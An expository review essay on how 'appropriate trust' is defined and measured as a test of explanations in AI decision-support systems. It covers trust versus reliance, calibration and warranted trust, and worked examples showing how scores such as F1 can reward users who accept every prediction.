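# Appropriate trust as a test of explanations in AI decision support: definitions, measures and evidence

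## Why explanations are judged by the trust they produce

An AI decision-support system is a program that recommends a decision to a person, who can accept or reject it. Nearly every such system is sometimes wrong, so its value depends partly on whether people can tell when to follow it. Researchers use the term "appropriate trust" for trust that matches the system's reliability. The term grew out of work on autopilots and industrial control, and researchers still disagree about what counts as a match.

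Over the past decade, appropriate trust has also become a test of explanations. Many AI systems can explain what a recommendation is based on, but inspecting the explanation rarely shows whether it is good. Researchers can instead study how users respond to it, since a useful explanation helps people accept the system's correct recommendations and reject its incorrect ones.

### A doctor, a classifier and a list of symptoms

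Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give an example in *Why Should I Trust You?* A classifier, a program that has learned from past cases to sort new ones into categories, receives a patient's record and returns "flu". The field calls this output a prediction, even though it concerns the present. The doctor sees the prediction beside a short list of symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor then accepts or rejects the prediction.

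A classifier's accuracy is the share of its predictions that are correct. Developers usually estimate it on labelled cases that they kept out of training. A doctor who knows that the flu classifier is 90% accurate still can't tell from that figure whether its prediction for a particular patient is correct.

An accuracy figure can also overstate how well a classifier works as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-back messages correctly. An explanation of one prediction then showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages belonged to the atheism group. The held-back messages shared this quirk, so testing on them did not expose the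 problem.

The explanation in both examples is post-hoc: a separate procedure produces it after the fact, for a model whose workings are too complicated to read directly. The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, LIME, works on one case at a time. It makes many altered copies of the case by removing features at random, such as a symptom or a word. It runs the classifier on every copy and gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. Then it fits a simple weighted sum, using only a few features, to the classifier's answers. The weights in that sum are what the doctor sees. In symbols, the explanation of a case x is

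ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, G is a family of simple models, L measures how badly a simple model g imitates f near x, πₓ is the weighting by closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The penalty keeps the list short enough to read. The term L keeps it faithful to the classifier, though only in the neighbourhood of the one case, and a weighted sum will imitate poorly if the classifier behaves irregularly even there.

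This formula does not include the true diagnosis. LIME fits its list to the classifier's predictions, so a wrong prediction gets the same kind of tidy list as a correct one. The list can expose an error only if the doctor notices that the symptoms on it are poor grounds for the diagnosis. Ribeiro and colleagues rely on this because people usually already know something about the domain. Experiments have to test whether that knowledge is enough in practice.

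They also distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use. The doctor could sensibly trust the flu classifier in general but distrust its prediction for this patient.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

The doctor's trust in the classifier is different from the decision to follow it. The standard statement of this difference comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust from psychology, sociology and engineering. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour, such as engaging the autopilot or entering "flu" in the record.

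Lee and See define trust as an attitude, but they found that some researchers define it as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, and others as the resulting behaviour. They chose attitude because equating trust with behaviour would attribute the effects of other factors to trust. Following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they set out a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but lack the time to engage it. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour, and operators who trusted themselves more than the machine tended to keep manual control.

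People's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. A doctor with a full waiting room may accept a prediction despite having little trust in it, and a very experienced doctor may overrule a system they think well of. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information helped people calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. It would therefore have seemed successful if judged by a questionnaire, but almost ineffective if judged by how often people accepted the advice. Even so, many papers use "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably.

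### Misuse, disuse and the origins of the idea

People can rely on automation too much, or they can neglect or underuse it. The usual names for these problems, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse leads people to monitor automation badly or to make decisions biased towards it. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who remain in charge of it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

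Lee and See collected real cases of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice that an automated navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. With the flu classifier, misuse means accepting "flu" for a patient who has something else, and disuse means overruling the classifier when it was right.

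Disuse often has an understandable cause. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which designers make more likely when they ignore how rare the condition is. Suppose a warning system catches 95% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 5% of those without it, and one patient in a hundred has the disease. Among 10,000 patients, the system raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones. It classifies 95% of patients correctly, yet about five in six alarms are false. A doctor who learns from this to ignore the alarms is responding to real experience, but will miss the 95 patients the system correctly flagged.

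Researchers worried about whether users' trust matched what a machine could do before these terms existed. Mehrotra and colleagues begin their history with the computer-based decision aids of the 1980s, when early studies found that users tended to over-trust the advice even when it was clearly wrong. In 1987 Muir proposed a model of trust between people and machines, meant to help calibrate users' trust in decision aids, that is, to match it to what the aid can do. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) credit Muir with the idea that trust begins with an accurate mental model, meaning an understanding of the system good enough to predict its behaviour. Lee and Moray followed in 1994 with work on trust and self-confidence. When Lee and See drew this research together, their first recommendation to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They also advised designers to show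 the automation's intermediate results in a form operators could follow, which is close to the modern case for explanations.

The idea of judging explanations by the trust they produce entered AI research largely through DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, set the goal of helping users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA had in mind users who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its recommendations to pursue. Three years later, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha described how the programme would evaluate its results. They argued that automatic measures were not enough because an explanation's effectiveness lies in how it helps people. The programme's teams therefore had to run experiments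 in which users worked with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, or a conventional system that could not explain itself. User satisfaction, the user's mental model, task performance and appropriate trust were to be measured separately, which allows for the possibility that people like an explanation that does not improve their judgement.

### Why more trust can be worse

Total trust means accepting every prediction, right or wrong. In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) call it adequate only if the model is 100% accurate, and misuse otherwise. If a flu classifier is 90% accurate, a doctor who trusts it totally will act on about ten wrong diagnoses in a hundred patients.

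However, a doctor who would get only eighty of the hundred right unaided still gains by accepting everything, and Lee and See allow that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong. Total trust may be the best policy for someone who cannot tell good predictions from bad. It is still a poor goal for an explanation, because a doctor who accepts everything is exactly as accurate as the classifier, whereas one who catches some of its errors without rejecting too many correct predictions can do better.

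An explanation can increase people's trust in a system while making their decisions worse. Suppose that the doctor, seeing only predictions, accepts 80 of the 90 correct ones and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. With explanations, the doctor finds the classifier more convincing and accepts 84 of the correct predictions and all 10 of the wrong ones. The doctor now catches none of the errors, down from six, and handles 84 predictions correctly, down from 86. Anyone who measured only the doctor's trust would report an improvement, because the number of accepted predictions rose from 84 to 94.

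Something like this happened in experiments that predate explainable AI. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed students slides of terrain and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with an automated aid to help. The students began by trusting the aid. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted. The students received a general account of why errors occur, not reasons for a particular prediction, so the result applies to LIME and similar methods only by analogy.

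The way a system presents its advice can have a similar effect. Among the studies that Lee and See reviewed, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures, and more realistic images led people to rely more on a target-detection aid. Visitors put more trust in websites with cool colours and a balanced layout. These features need not be related to how well the system performs. An explanation also adds detail and polish to the screen, so it could well raise trust whatever it contains.

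Research on explanations and trust has mostly measured how much people trust AI. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies, selected from 1,305 search results, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. The correlation is statistically reliable but small, corresponding to about 4% of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. A positive correlation would appear whether explanations helped people recognise correct predictions or made them credulous.

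### The case for appropriate trust as a common measure

Löfström and colleagues arrived at appropriate trust while looking for criteria that could be used to compare explanation methods. Researchers had produced many methods and many criteria for judging them, but most of the criteria suited the study of one method at a time. To find criteria that would support comparison, Löfström and colleagues reviewed existing surveys. They searched research databases for "trust" and "explanation method" and found 250 articles. After reading the abstracts, they kept 36, of which nine were surveys. They found six more surveys by following references backwards and citations forwards. The fifteen surveys, published between 2017 and 2021, cover between 739 and 2,750 articles, depending on how far their reading lists overlap.

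They extracted every criterion in these surveys that came with a way to measure it and merged those with similar definitions. They then assigned the remaining eleven to the model, the explanation or the user.

| Aspect | Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Performance | How correct the model's predictions are |
| Model | Fairness | Whether predictions are free of bias against protected groups |
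| Model | Privacy | Whether the model protects sensitive information |
| Model | Reliability | How much small changes in the input alter the prediction |
| Explanation | Identity | Whether identical cases get identical explanations |
| Explanation | Separability | Whether different cases get different explanations |
| Explanation | Novelty | Whether the case lies far from the training data |
| Explanation | Representativeness | How many cases the explanations cover |
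| Explanation | Fidelity | How accurately the explanation reflects the model |
| User | Appropriate trust | How well users tell correct from erroneous predictions, and act on it |
| User | Explanation satisfaction | How far users feel they understand the system and its explanations |

Löfström and colleagues report that more than half of the surveys named four of these criteria as necessary: performance, appropriate trust, explanation satisfaction and fidelity. The count is rough. Their list of sources has nine entries for fairness and only seven for fidelity, although fidelity is among the four and fairness is not. The entry for appropriate trust also includes surveys that wrote of "trust", "calibrated trust" or "reliance", which are different things under Lee and See's distinctions. The tally is therefore better evidence that the field cares about trust in some form than that it had agreed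 on appropriate trust as a criterion.

Their argument for the criterion does not depend on the tally. Researchers usually measure satisfaction by asking users to rate statements, such as whether they understood the explanation and found it relevant, and they often ask only a few people from one selected group. Suppose ten radiologists give a bar chart 4.2 out of 5 and thirty students give a written explanation 3.9. We can't tell from these scores which explanation is better, because each group rated only one of them. Other subjective criteria, such as curiosity and expectation, are even harder to measure.

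Löfström and colleagues propose treating all of these as contents of the user's mental model and measuring its effects. If an explanation has helped the doctor understand the classifier, the doctor should be better at spotting its mistakes. Whether a prediction is correct does not depend on the doctor's feelings or the format of the explanation, so experimenters can score the doctor's choices to accept or reject predictions against the truth and compare the scores for two explanation methods. The scores rank the methods but do not show whether either is good enough, because none of the surveys gave a threshold. Löfström and colleagues keep the subjective criteria for developing a single method, where it helps to know what users find confusing.

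The argument for judging explanations by the trust they produce is strongest when the methods are tested together, because a user's score depends not only on the explanation but also on how obvious the classifier's errors are and how much the user knows about the subject. Two explanation methods can be compared if, for example, similar doctors use them with the same classifier and the same patients. Scores from separate studies with different tasks are not much easier to compare than satisfaction ratings.

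Löfström and colleagues also use the term "appropriate trust" somewhat loosely. In one place they write that users should not trust a model's predictions more than its accuracy warrants, which is a rule about the overall level of trust. Elsewhere they define appropriate trust as the ability to distinguish correct predictions from erroneous ones and act accordingly, which concerns individual cases. A doctor could follow the first rule and still accept the wrong predictions.

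## The view that overall trust should match the model's accuracy

The rule that users should trust a model no more than its accuracy warrants comes from research on automation, where it has a second half: they should not trust it any less than that either. On this view, a doctor who believes that the flu classifier is right nine times in ten trusts it appropriately if it really is right nine times in ten. Mehrotra and colleagues write the rule as an equation, in which trust is appropriate if and only if

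T(human, agent)(belief) = TW(agent)

The left side is the trust that results from a person's beliefs about the system, and the right side is the system's actual trustworthiness. The person over-trusts the system if the left side is larger and under-trusts it if the left side is smaller. Of the 65 papers in the review, 38% treated appropriate trust or a related idea as a match between what people think a system can do and what it can actually do.

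### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See drew the rule as a graph, with the automation's capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Calibration is the match between the two, so well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. They paired calibration with resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. Suppose a doctor uses three classifiers with accuracies of 65%, 80% and 95%, and trusts each as if it were 80% accurate. The doctor's trust is right on average, but it has poor resolution and fits only one of the three. According to *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, users respond more to moderate and large differences in reliability than to small ones, so some loss of resolution is probably normal.

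In Lee and See's terms, trust has high functional specificity if it follows the capabilities of separate parts or modes of a system, and high temporal specificity if it follows changes from one moment or situation to the next. Suppose the flu classifier is right about 76 of 80 adults and 14 of 20 children. It is 90% accurate overall, but 95% accurate for adults and 70% for children. A doctor who trusts it at 90% for every patient is calibrated overall, but trusts it too little for adults and too much for children. If the doctor can correctly diagnose 16 of the 20 children without help, the doctor would do better to follow the classifier only for the adults.

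Temporal specificity matters most for systems whose performance depends on conditions, such as an automated car that drives well in dry weather and poorly in rain. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes drivers as well calibrated if they expect the car to hand back control and get ready to take the wheel.

A doctor whose trust was perfectly specific would adjust it for each prediction, and so would tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Lee and See's account therefore allows for judging individual cases. Experimenters have mostly studied the least specific kind of trust, comparing people's trust with one reliability figure for a whole system.

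### Comparing trust ratings with reliability

In the usual experiment, researchers control how often a system is right, let people use it, and ask them to rate how much they trust it. Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, did this with a phishing warning system that was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, depending on the participant. They were interested in the difference between learning a system's reliability from a description and learning it from use. In an experiment by de Visser and colleagues, which Mehrotra and colleagues describe, the same people used one system while its reliability fell from 100% to 67%, then to 50% and finally to 0%. Following the same people helps because some people are more trusting than others, whatever system they use.

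*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers that reported experiments on calibration. It excluded studies that only compared users' trust with and without an explanation. Judging whether a rise in trust is appropriate requires knowing how good the system is.

They found that researchers most often tested whether people trusted a highly reliable system more than an unreliable one. This comparison is only relative. If people rate their trust in a 90% reliable system at 4.3 out of 5 and in a 60% reliable one at 3.9, they have ranked the two correctly, but they may still trust the weaker system far too much, or trust both too little.

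In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) had people screen baggage with an automated aid whose reliability rose or fell in steps between 80% and 95%. One of their measures was trust sensitivity, the extent to which a person's trust changes when the aid's reliability does. They pointed out that a very sensitive person might overreact and so rely on the aid badly.

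Merritt and colleagues found that calibration had little association with how well people did the task or noticed the aid's failures. This is a difficulty for the view, because calibrated trust is supposed to lead to better decisions. The narrow range of reliability may partly explain this result. Someone who was less than 80% accurate unaided and couldn't spot the aid's errors would have done best to follow it every time, however much their trust changed.

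A few researchers don't compare trust with measured performance. The study in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* didn't measure the system's performance, so users judged for themselves whether their trust matched it. Such judgments can't replace the comparison, because people who trust a system too much usually think it deserves that trust.

### Why a trust rating is not a percentage

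Testing the equation directly would require measuring trust and reliability on the same scale. Suppose a user rates their trust in the flu classifier as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Dividing by five gives 80%, while treating 1 as no trust and 5 as complete trust gives 75%. Neither conversion is well justified, because the labels beside the numbers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", don't correspond to any share of correct predictions. The step from 2 to 3 may also represent a different change in trust than the step from 4 to 5.

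Many questionnaires also ask about more than accuracy. Some cover a system's integrity and transparency as well as its ability, so a user could reasonably give a very accurate system a middling score. Mehrotra and colleagues add that a system's appearance can affect ratings even if the system never makes a mistake. They conclude that it is difficult to match ratings to performance levels, although about 40% of the papers they reviewed compared some measure of users' beliefs with the system's capabilities. Averaging can also hide poor calibration. If half of the users trust a model completely and the other half trust it at 60%, their average trust is 80%, and an 80% accurate model would appear to have perfectly calibrated users.

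One way around the difficulty is to ask people how likely the system is to be right, since an estimate of 80% can be compared with an accuracy of 80%. Such an estimate is closer to a belief than to trust as Lee and See define it, but the equation is about beliefs anyway.

Even then, researchers have to decide which figure the estimate should match. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK the output of an AI system that classified skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles. Each participant judged fifteen cases, and for each one saw the image, a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the parts of the image that had most influenced the prediction. They rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its quality, with a bonus for accurate estimates.

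Ventura and colleagues compared these judgements with the system's overall accuracy, which they had told participants in simple terms, and with its performance on the fifteen cases that each person saw. These two figures can easily differ. A model that is 80% accurate in the long run will get between 10 and 14 of 15 randomly chosen cases right (67% to 93%) about nine times in ten. Users who rely on their own experience could therefore reach quite different levels of trust from those who rely on the published figure, and both would have good grounds.

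Participants' judgements did not come closer to the system's performance over the fifteen cases. Only the researchers knew the true diagnoses, so participants could not learn from the system's mistakes. Only one of the introductions that Ventura and colleagues tried reliably affected calibration, and only for ratings of individual cases. It warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a great deal. The set of fifteen cases people saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction they read. Participants also had trouble separating trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, so asking them to estimate accuracy may not give a very different answer from asking how much they trust the system.

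### A matching level of trust can go with poor decisions

Better questionnaires would not remove the main difficulty, which is that a person can have exactly the right level of trust and still decide badly. Take a model that is 80% accurate on choices between two options, so that anyone who rejects a wrong prediction automatically picks the right answer. Suppose a user turns the matching rule into behaviour by accepting 80% of the predictions, chosen at random. The user is right after accepting a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one:

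0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

The user is right 68% of the time. Someone who accepted every recommendation would be right 80% of the time, despite trusting the model more than its accuracy warrants.

The same thing happens with any model that is better than chance. If its accuracy is a and the user accepts a random share p of its predictions, the user is right with probability pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). When a is above one half, this probability rises steadily with p, so a user who picks at random does best by accepting every prediction. If p is instead set equal to a, the user is right 82% of the time with a model that is 90% accurate, and 52% of the time with one that is 60% accurate.

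Users don't normally choose at random which predictions to reject, and their choice makes a large difference. The following table shows this for 100 predictions by the 80% accurate model.

| What the user accepts | Correct predictions accepted (of 80) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| A random 80 | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| The 80 correct ones | 80 | 0 | 100 |
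| All the wrong ones and 60 correct ones | 60 | 20 | 60 |

The last three users each accept 80 predictions but make from 60 to 100 right decisions. A user who rejects 20 predictions has to be right about at least ten of them to do as well as someone who accepts everything. Since a fifth of the model's predictions are wrong, the user has to find errors at two and a half times the rate of someone picking at random.

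If an explanation helps a user move from the second row to the third, the user makes 32 more right decisions in a hundred but accepts the same number of predictions, and may well hold the same, correct belief about the model's accuracy. A researcher who measured only overall trust would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

### Warranted trust and trust in a contract

A user's trust may also match a model's accuracy by accident. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) therefore calls trust warranted if it results from the model's trustworthiness, meaning that a change in the model's real ability would change the user's trust.

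Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the user will often be right. But the interface does not make the model accurate, and the user would keep trusting the model if it got worse. Suppose a doctor trusts the flu classifier at 90% because of its layout, and it really is 90% accurate, so trust equals accuracy. If a new strain of flu then reduces the classifier's accuracy to 70%, the doctor has no reason to notice, because the layout has not changed.

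Mehrotra and colleagues accept that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as when a shopper trusts a website for its attractive design without knowing much about the products. Jacovi and colleagues agree that such trust won't disappoint anyone while the system is good, but they want researchers to test for it and minimize it. Jacovi and colleagues' position seems better for a system that will change or be used on new kinds of cases, because trust like the shopper's may then no longer be appropriate.

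They propose testing for warranted trust by measuring people's trust in a model, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. The experiments with 60% to 90% reliable systems come close to this procedure. Ratings from such an experiment are weak evidence that trust matches reliability, for the reasons above, but much better evidence that reliability affects trust. Either can be true without the other. For example, if a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and a user's estimate of that accuracy falls from 99% to 95%, the user has responded to the change but still trusts the model far too much.

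Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trusting a model always means trusting it to do some particular thing, which they call a contract. A contract can be explicit or implicit. Examples include being correct, protecting privacy and not discriminating by race. A person may have good reason to trust a model with one of these but not another.

Even trusting a model to "be correct" can involve several different contracts. The disease alarm described earlier catches 95% of the patients who have the disease, but only about one in six of its alarms is genuine. A doctor should therefore trust it a great deal to catch the disease, but put very little trust in an alarm as a sign that the patient is ill. Ventura and colleagues faced the same problem, and compared their participants' judgements with several measures of performance, including the share of melanoma predictions that were right and the share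 of melanomas that the system found.

A model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice can still be useful to someone who knows when it is wrong. This is the strongest counterexample to the matching view, because the model's accuracy seems to warrant no trust at all. Jacovi and colleagues imagine that such a model's errors follow a pattern, as they would if a credit-scoring model worked better for some groups of applicants than for others, and that an explanation reveals the pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is right for 90% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size. A user who knows this can accept its predictions for the first group, reverse them for the second, and be right 90% of the time, even though the model's accuracy is still 50%. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate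 its correct predictions from its wrong ones, which is very different from believing that it performs well in general.

They recognise that warranted trust can also come from a model's record, such as its results on test cases, provided the tests resemble the cases the model will be used on. The tests of the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues built did not meet this condition, so anyone who matched their trust to its 94% test accuracy would have trusted it too much on messages from elsewhere.

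### When users cannot spot the errors

Defenders of the matching view have a good reply to the example of the user who accepts a random 80% of the predictions. This user correctly believes that the model is 80% accurate but draws the wrong conclusion about what to do. Trust is an attitude separate from the act of accepting a prediction, and the matching view doesn't imply that users should accept predictions in proportion to their trust. If users can't tell which predictions are wrong, and would be right less than 80% of the time on their own, then knowing that the model is 80% accurate is a reason to accept every prediction.

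These users decide whether to follow the model based only on their overall belief about its accuracy. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time unaided. If they think the 80% accurate model is only 60% accurate, they will ignore it and make ten fewer right decisions in every hundred than if they had followed it. If they think a 60% accurate model is 80% accurate, they will follow it and make ten fewer than they would have made alone. Their estimate needs to be roughly right but not exact, since any estimate above 70% leads to the same choice.

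Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex for people to understand completely, as it is for most users of a modern classifier. Sometimes there are no individual predictions to judge. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that the user of a self-driving car has to accept or reject the system as a whole. They also describe an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues, in which people learned what an automated vehicle could and could not do. The information raised trust in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle, and people had fewer accidents with the less capable one. Based on trust ratings alone, the increased trust in the less capable vehicle would have looked like over-trust.

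Some evidence suggests that people perform worse when they trust a good system too little. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants compared faces with the help of a recognition system that was 95% accurate. Those who trusted the system improved more than those who did not, but both groups remained less accurate than the system alone. Even the trusting participants overruled it too often, or on the wrong occasions, and would have done better to accept all of its answers. People also tended to improve more the more their trust in the system exceeded their confidence in themselves, but this correlation of 0.32 doesn't establish that trust caused the improvement.

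The reply justifies calibration as a goal for users, but it is a weak argument for explanations. A user who needs to know that a model is 80% accurate can be told so, as long as the figure comes from a sound test. The list of symptoms beside a flu diagnosis is a poor substitute, because it doesn't show how often the classifier is right. An explanation adds something to the accuracy figure only if it helps the user decide which predictions to reject.

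## The binary test: accepting correct predictions and rejecting erroneous ones

Researchers can test directly whether users know which predictions to reject by having them accept or reject each one and checking whether they were right. Users don't rate their trust, so researchers don't have to convert ratings into percentages. But researchers still have to combine the answers into a score, and users can raise some common scores by accepting every prediction.

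### Counting good decisions

In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) define appropriate trust case by case, as following a correct recommendation or not following an incorrect one. Following an incorrect recommendation is overtrust, and not following a correct one is undertrust. Their participants identified leaves with the help of a classifier, and the researchers calculated the share of 27 trials in each category.

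The classifier was right in 20 of the 27 trials. A participant who followed it every time would therefore score 0.74 for appropriate trust, 0.26 for overtrust and 0 for undertrust. Because the scores are shares of all the trials, overtrust can't exceed 0.26, while undertrust can reach 0.74. Someone who followed all seven wrong recommendations and rejected seven of the 20 correct ones would score 0.26 on both, despite accepting every wrong recommendation and rejecting only about a third of the correct ones.

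The definition in *Are Explanations Helpful?* by Wang and Yin (2021) is almost the same. They count the tasks in which participants used the model's prediction when it was correct or didn't use it when it was wrong. In a passage that Mehrotra and colleagues quote, they add that this is "effectively participants' final decision accuracy". That is true for their tasks, which had two possible answers, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, but not for the leaves, which came from ten species. A participant could show appropriate trust by rejecting an incorrect prediction of "hazel" without identifying the leaf.

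Some researchers define appropriate trust more narrowly. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) describes work in which following correct predictions counts as appropriate trust but rejecting wrong ones does not. Under this definition, someone who accepts every prediction shows the maximum possible appropriate trust and the maximum possible overtrust.

### Treating the user as a classifier

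*On the Definition of Appropriate Trust* (Löfström, 2023) applies the standard machine-learning scores for binary classifiers to people. The user classifies each of the model's predictions as correct or erroneous by trusting or mistrusting it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The prediction is correct | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user trusts it | True trust (Tt) | False trust (Ft) |
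| The user mistrusts it | False mistrust (Fm) | True mistrust (Tm) |

Löfström then defines three scores:

User precision = Tt / (Tt + Ft)

User recall = Tt / (Tt + Fm)

Appropriate user trust = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

User precision is the share of trusted predictions that were correct. Löfström defines misuse as low precision, since a user who trusts too readily will trust many wrong predictions. User recall is the share of correct predictions that the user trusted, and low recall is disuse. The third formula is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the other two. It stays close to the lower of the two. For example, a user with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 has an F1 of 0.33, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6.

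Löfström illustrates the scores with an earlier study in which six experts judged a program that classified newspaper texts. Each expert saw six predictions, some confident and correct, some confident and wrong, and some with a probability of around 0.5. Löfström left out the uncertain ones because they had no clear label. This left 12 answers about correct predictions, of which 11 expressed trust and 1 mistrust, and 12 about wrong predictions, of which 7 expressed trust and 5 mistrust.

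Precision = 11 / (11 + 7) = 0.61

Recall = 11 / (11 + 1) = 0.92

F1 = 2 × 0.61 × 0.92 / (0.61 + 0.92) = 0.73

The experts hardly ever rejected a correct prediction, but nearly four in ten of the predictions they trusted were wrong. This fits the original study, which found that the explanations had persuaded some experts to accept the program's predictions. But there were only 24 predictions, and someone who accepted 18 of them at random would accept at least 11 of the 12 correct ones about 8% of the time.

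Löfström also extends the scores to models that predict a number, for which "correct" and "wrong" have no obvious meaning. The user gives an interval that they believe contains the true value, making it wider if they are less sure, and the researcher checks whether it does. Suppose a model predicts a six-day hospital stay and the doctor answers "five to eight". If the patient leaves after seven days, the interval contains the true value. The idea comes from conformal regression, which puts intervals around a model's predictions so that the intervals contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

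To use this, researchers would have to account for the width of the interval, because a doctor who always answered "between zero and a hundred days" would nearly always be right. They would also need a second yes-or-no fact about each case, because "inside" and "outside" are only two outcomes and the table has four. For instance, they could record whether the doctor's interval includes the model's prediction, as a sign that the doctor accepted it.

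### F1 rewards accepting everything

The F1 formula simplifies to

F1 = 2Tt / (2Tt + Ft + Fm)

True mistrust does not appear in it. Rejecting one more wrong prediction does still raise the score in a given test, because it removes a case of false trust. But a user gets full credit for accepting correct predictions without having to reject anything. If a model's accuracy is p, a user who accepts everything has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

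F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Accepting every prediction unread would give an F1 of 0.67 in the experts' test, where half of the predictions were correct. The experts scored 0.73, which is only slightly better. With a 90% accurate model, accepting everything scores 0.95. Rejecting everything scores 0, although it takes equally little judgement. In their earlier survey, Löfström and colleagues described the ideal result as one in which users identify all the correct predictions and all the erroneous ones. F1 reaches its maximum in that case, but below that maximum it doesn't weight the two tasks equally.

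The doctor who accepted all ten of the flu classifier's errors after seeing explanations shows how much F1 can leave out. The table adds a second doctor, who rejects all ten errors but also ten correct predictions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct predictions that the user accepted and the share of wrong predictions that the user rejected.

| User | Correct accepted (of 90) | Wrong accepted (of 10) | Right decisions | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
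|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor without explanations | 80 | 4 | 86 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Doctor with explanations | 84 | 10 | 84 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Second doctor | 80 | 0 | 90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Anyone who accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The explanations left the doctor unable to catch errors, but F1 fell by less than 0.01. The second doctor caught every error, yet scored a slightly lower F1 than someone who accepted every prediction.

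The problem also affects real experiments. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge a language model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw a different kind of explanation or none. Half of the answers were wrong, so anyone who accepted every answer would get an F1 of 0.667. All five groups scored lower than that, and the best group scored 0.658.

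Changing the balance between precision and recall can help or make matters worse. The general formula is

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Palod and colleagues also report F0.5, which gives more weight to precision and so suits cases in which accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake. Löfström's six experts score 0.65 on F0.5, and someone who accepts everything would score 0.56. F2 gives more weight to recall, and so to disuse, although Löfström suggests it for cases in which the main aim is to reduce false positives. The experts' F2 is 0.83, the same as if they had accepted everything.

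### Telling predictions apart and being ready to accept them

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, because accepting everything and rejecting everything both score 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy. For the six experts, it is (11/12 + 5/12) / 2 = 0.67. However, users who behave very differently can get the same score. A user who accepts 95% of correct predictions and rejects 40% of wrong ones scores 0.675, as does a user who accepts 60% and rejects 75%.

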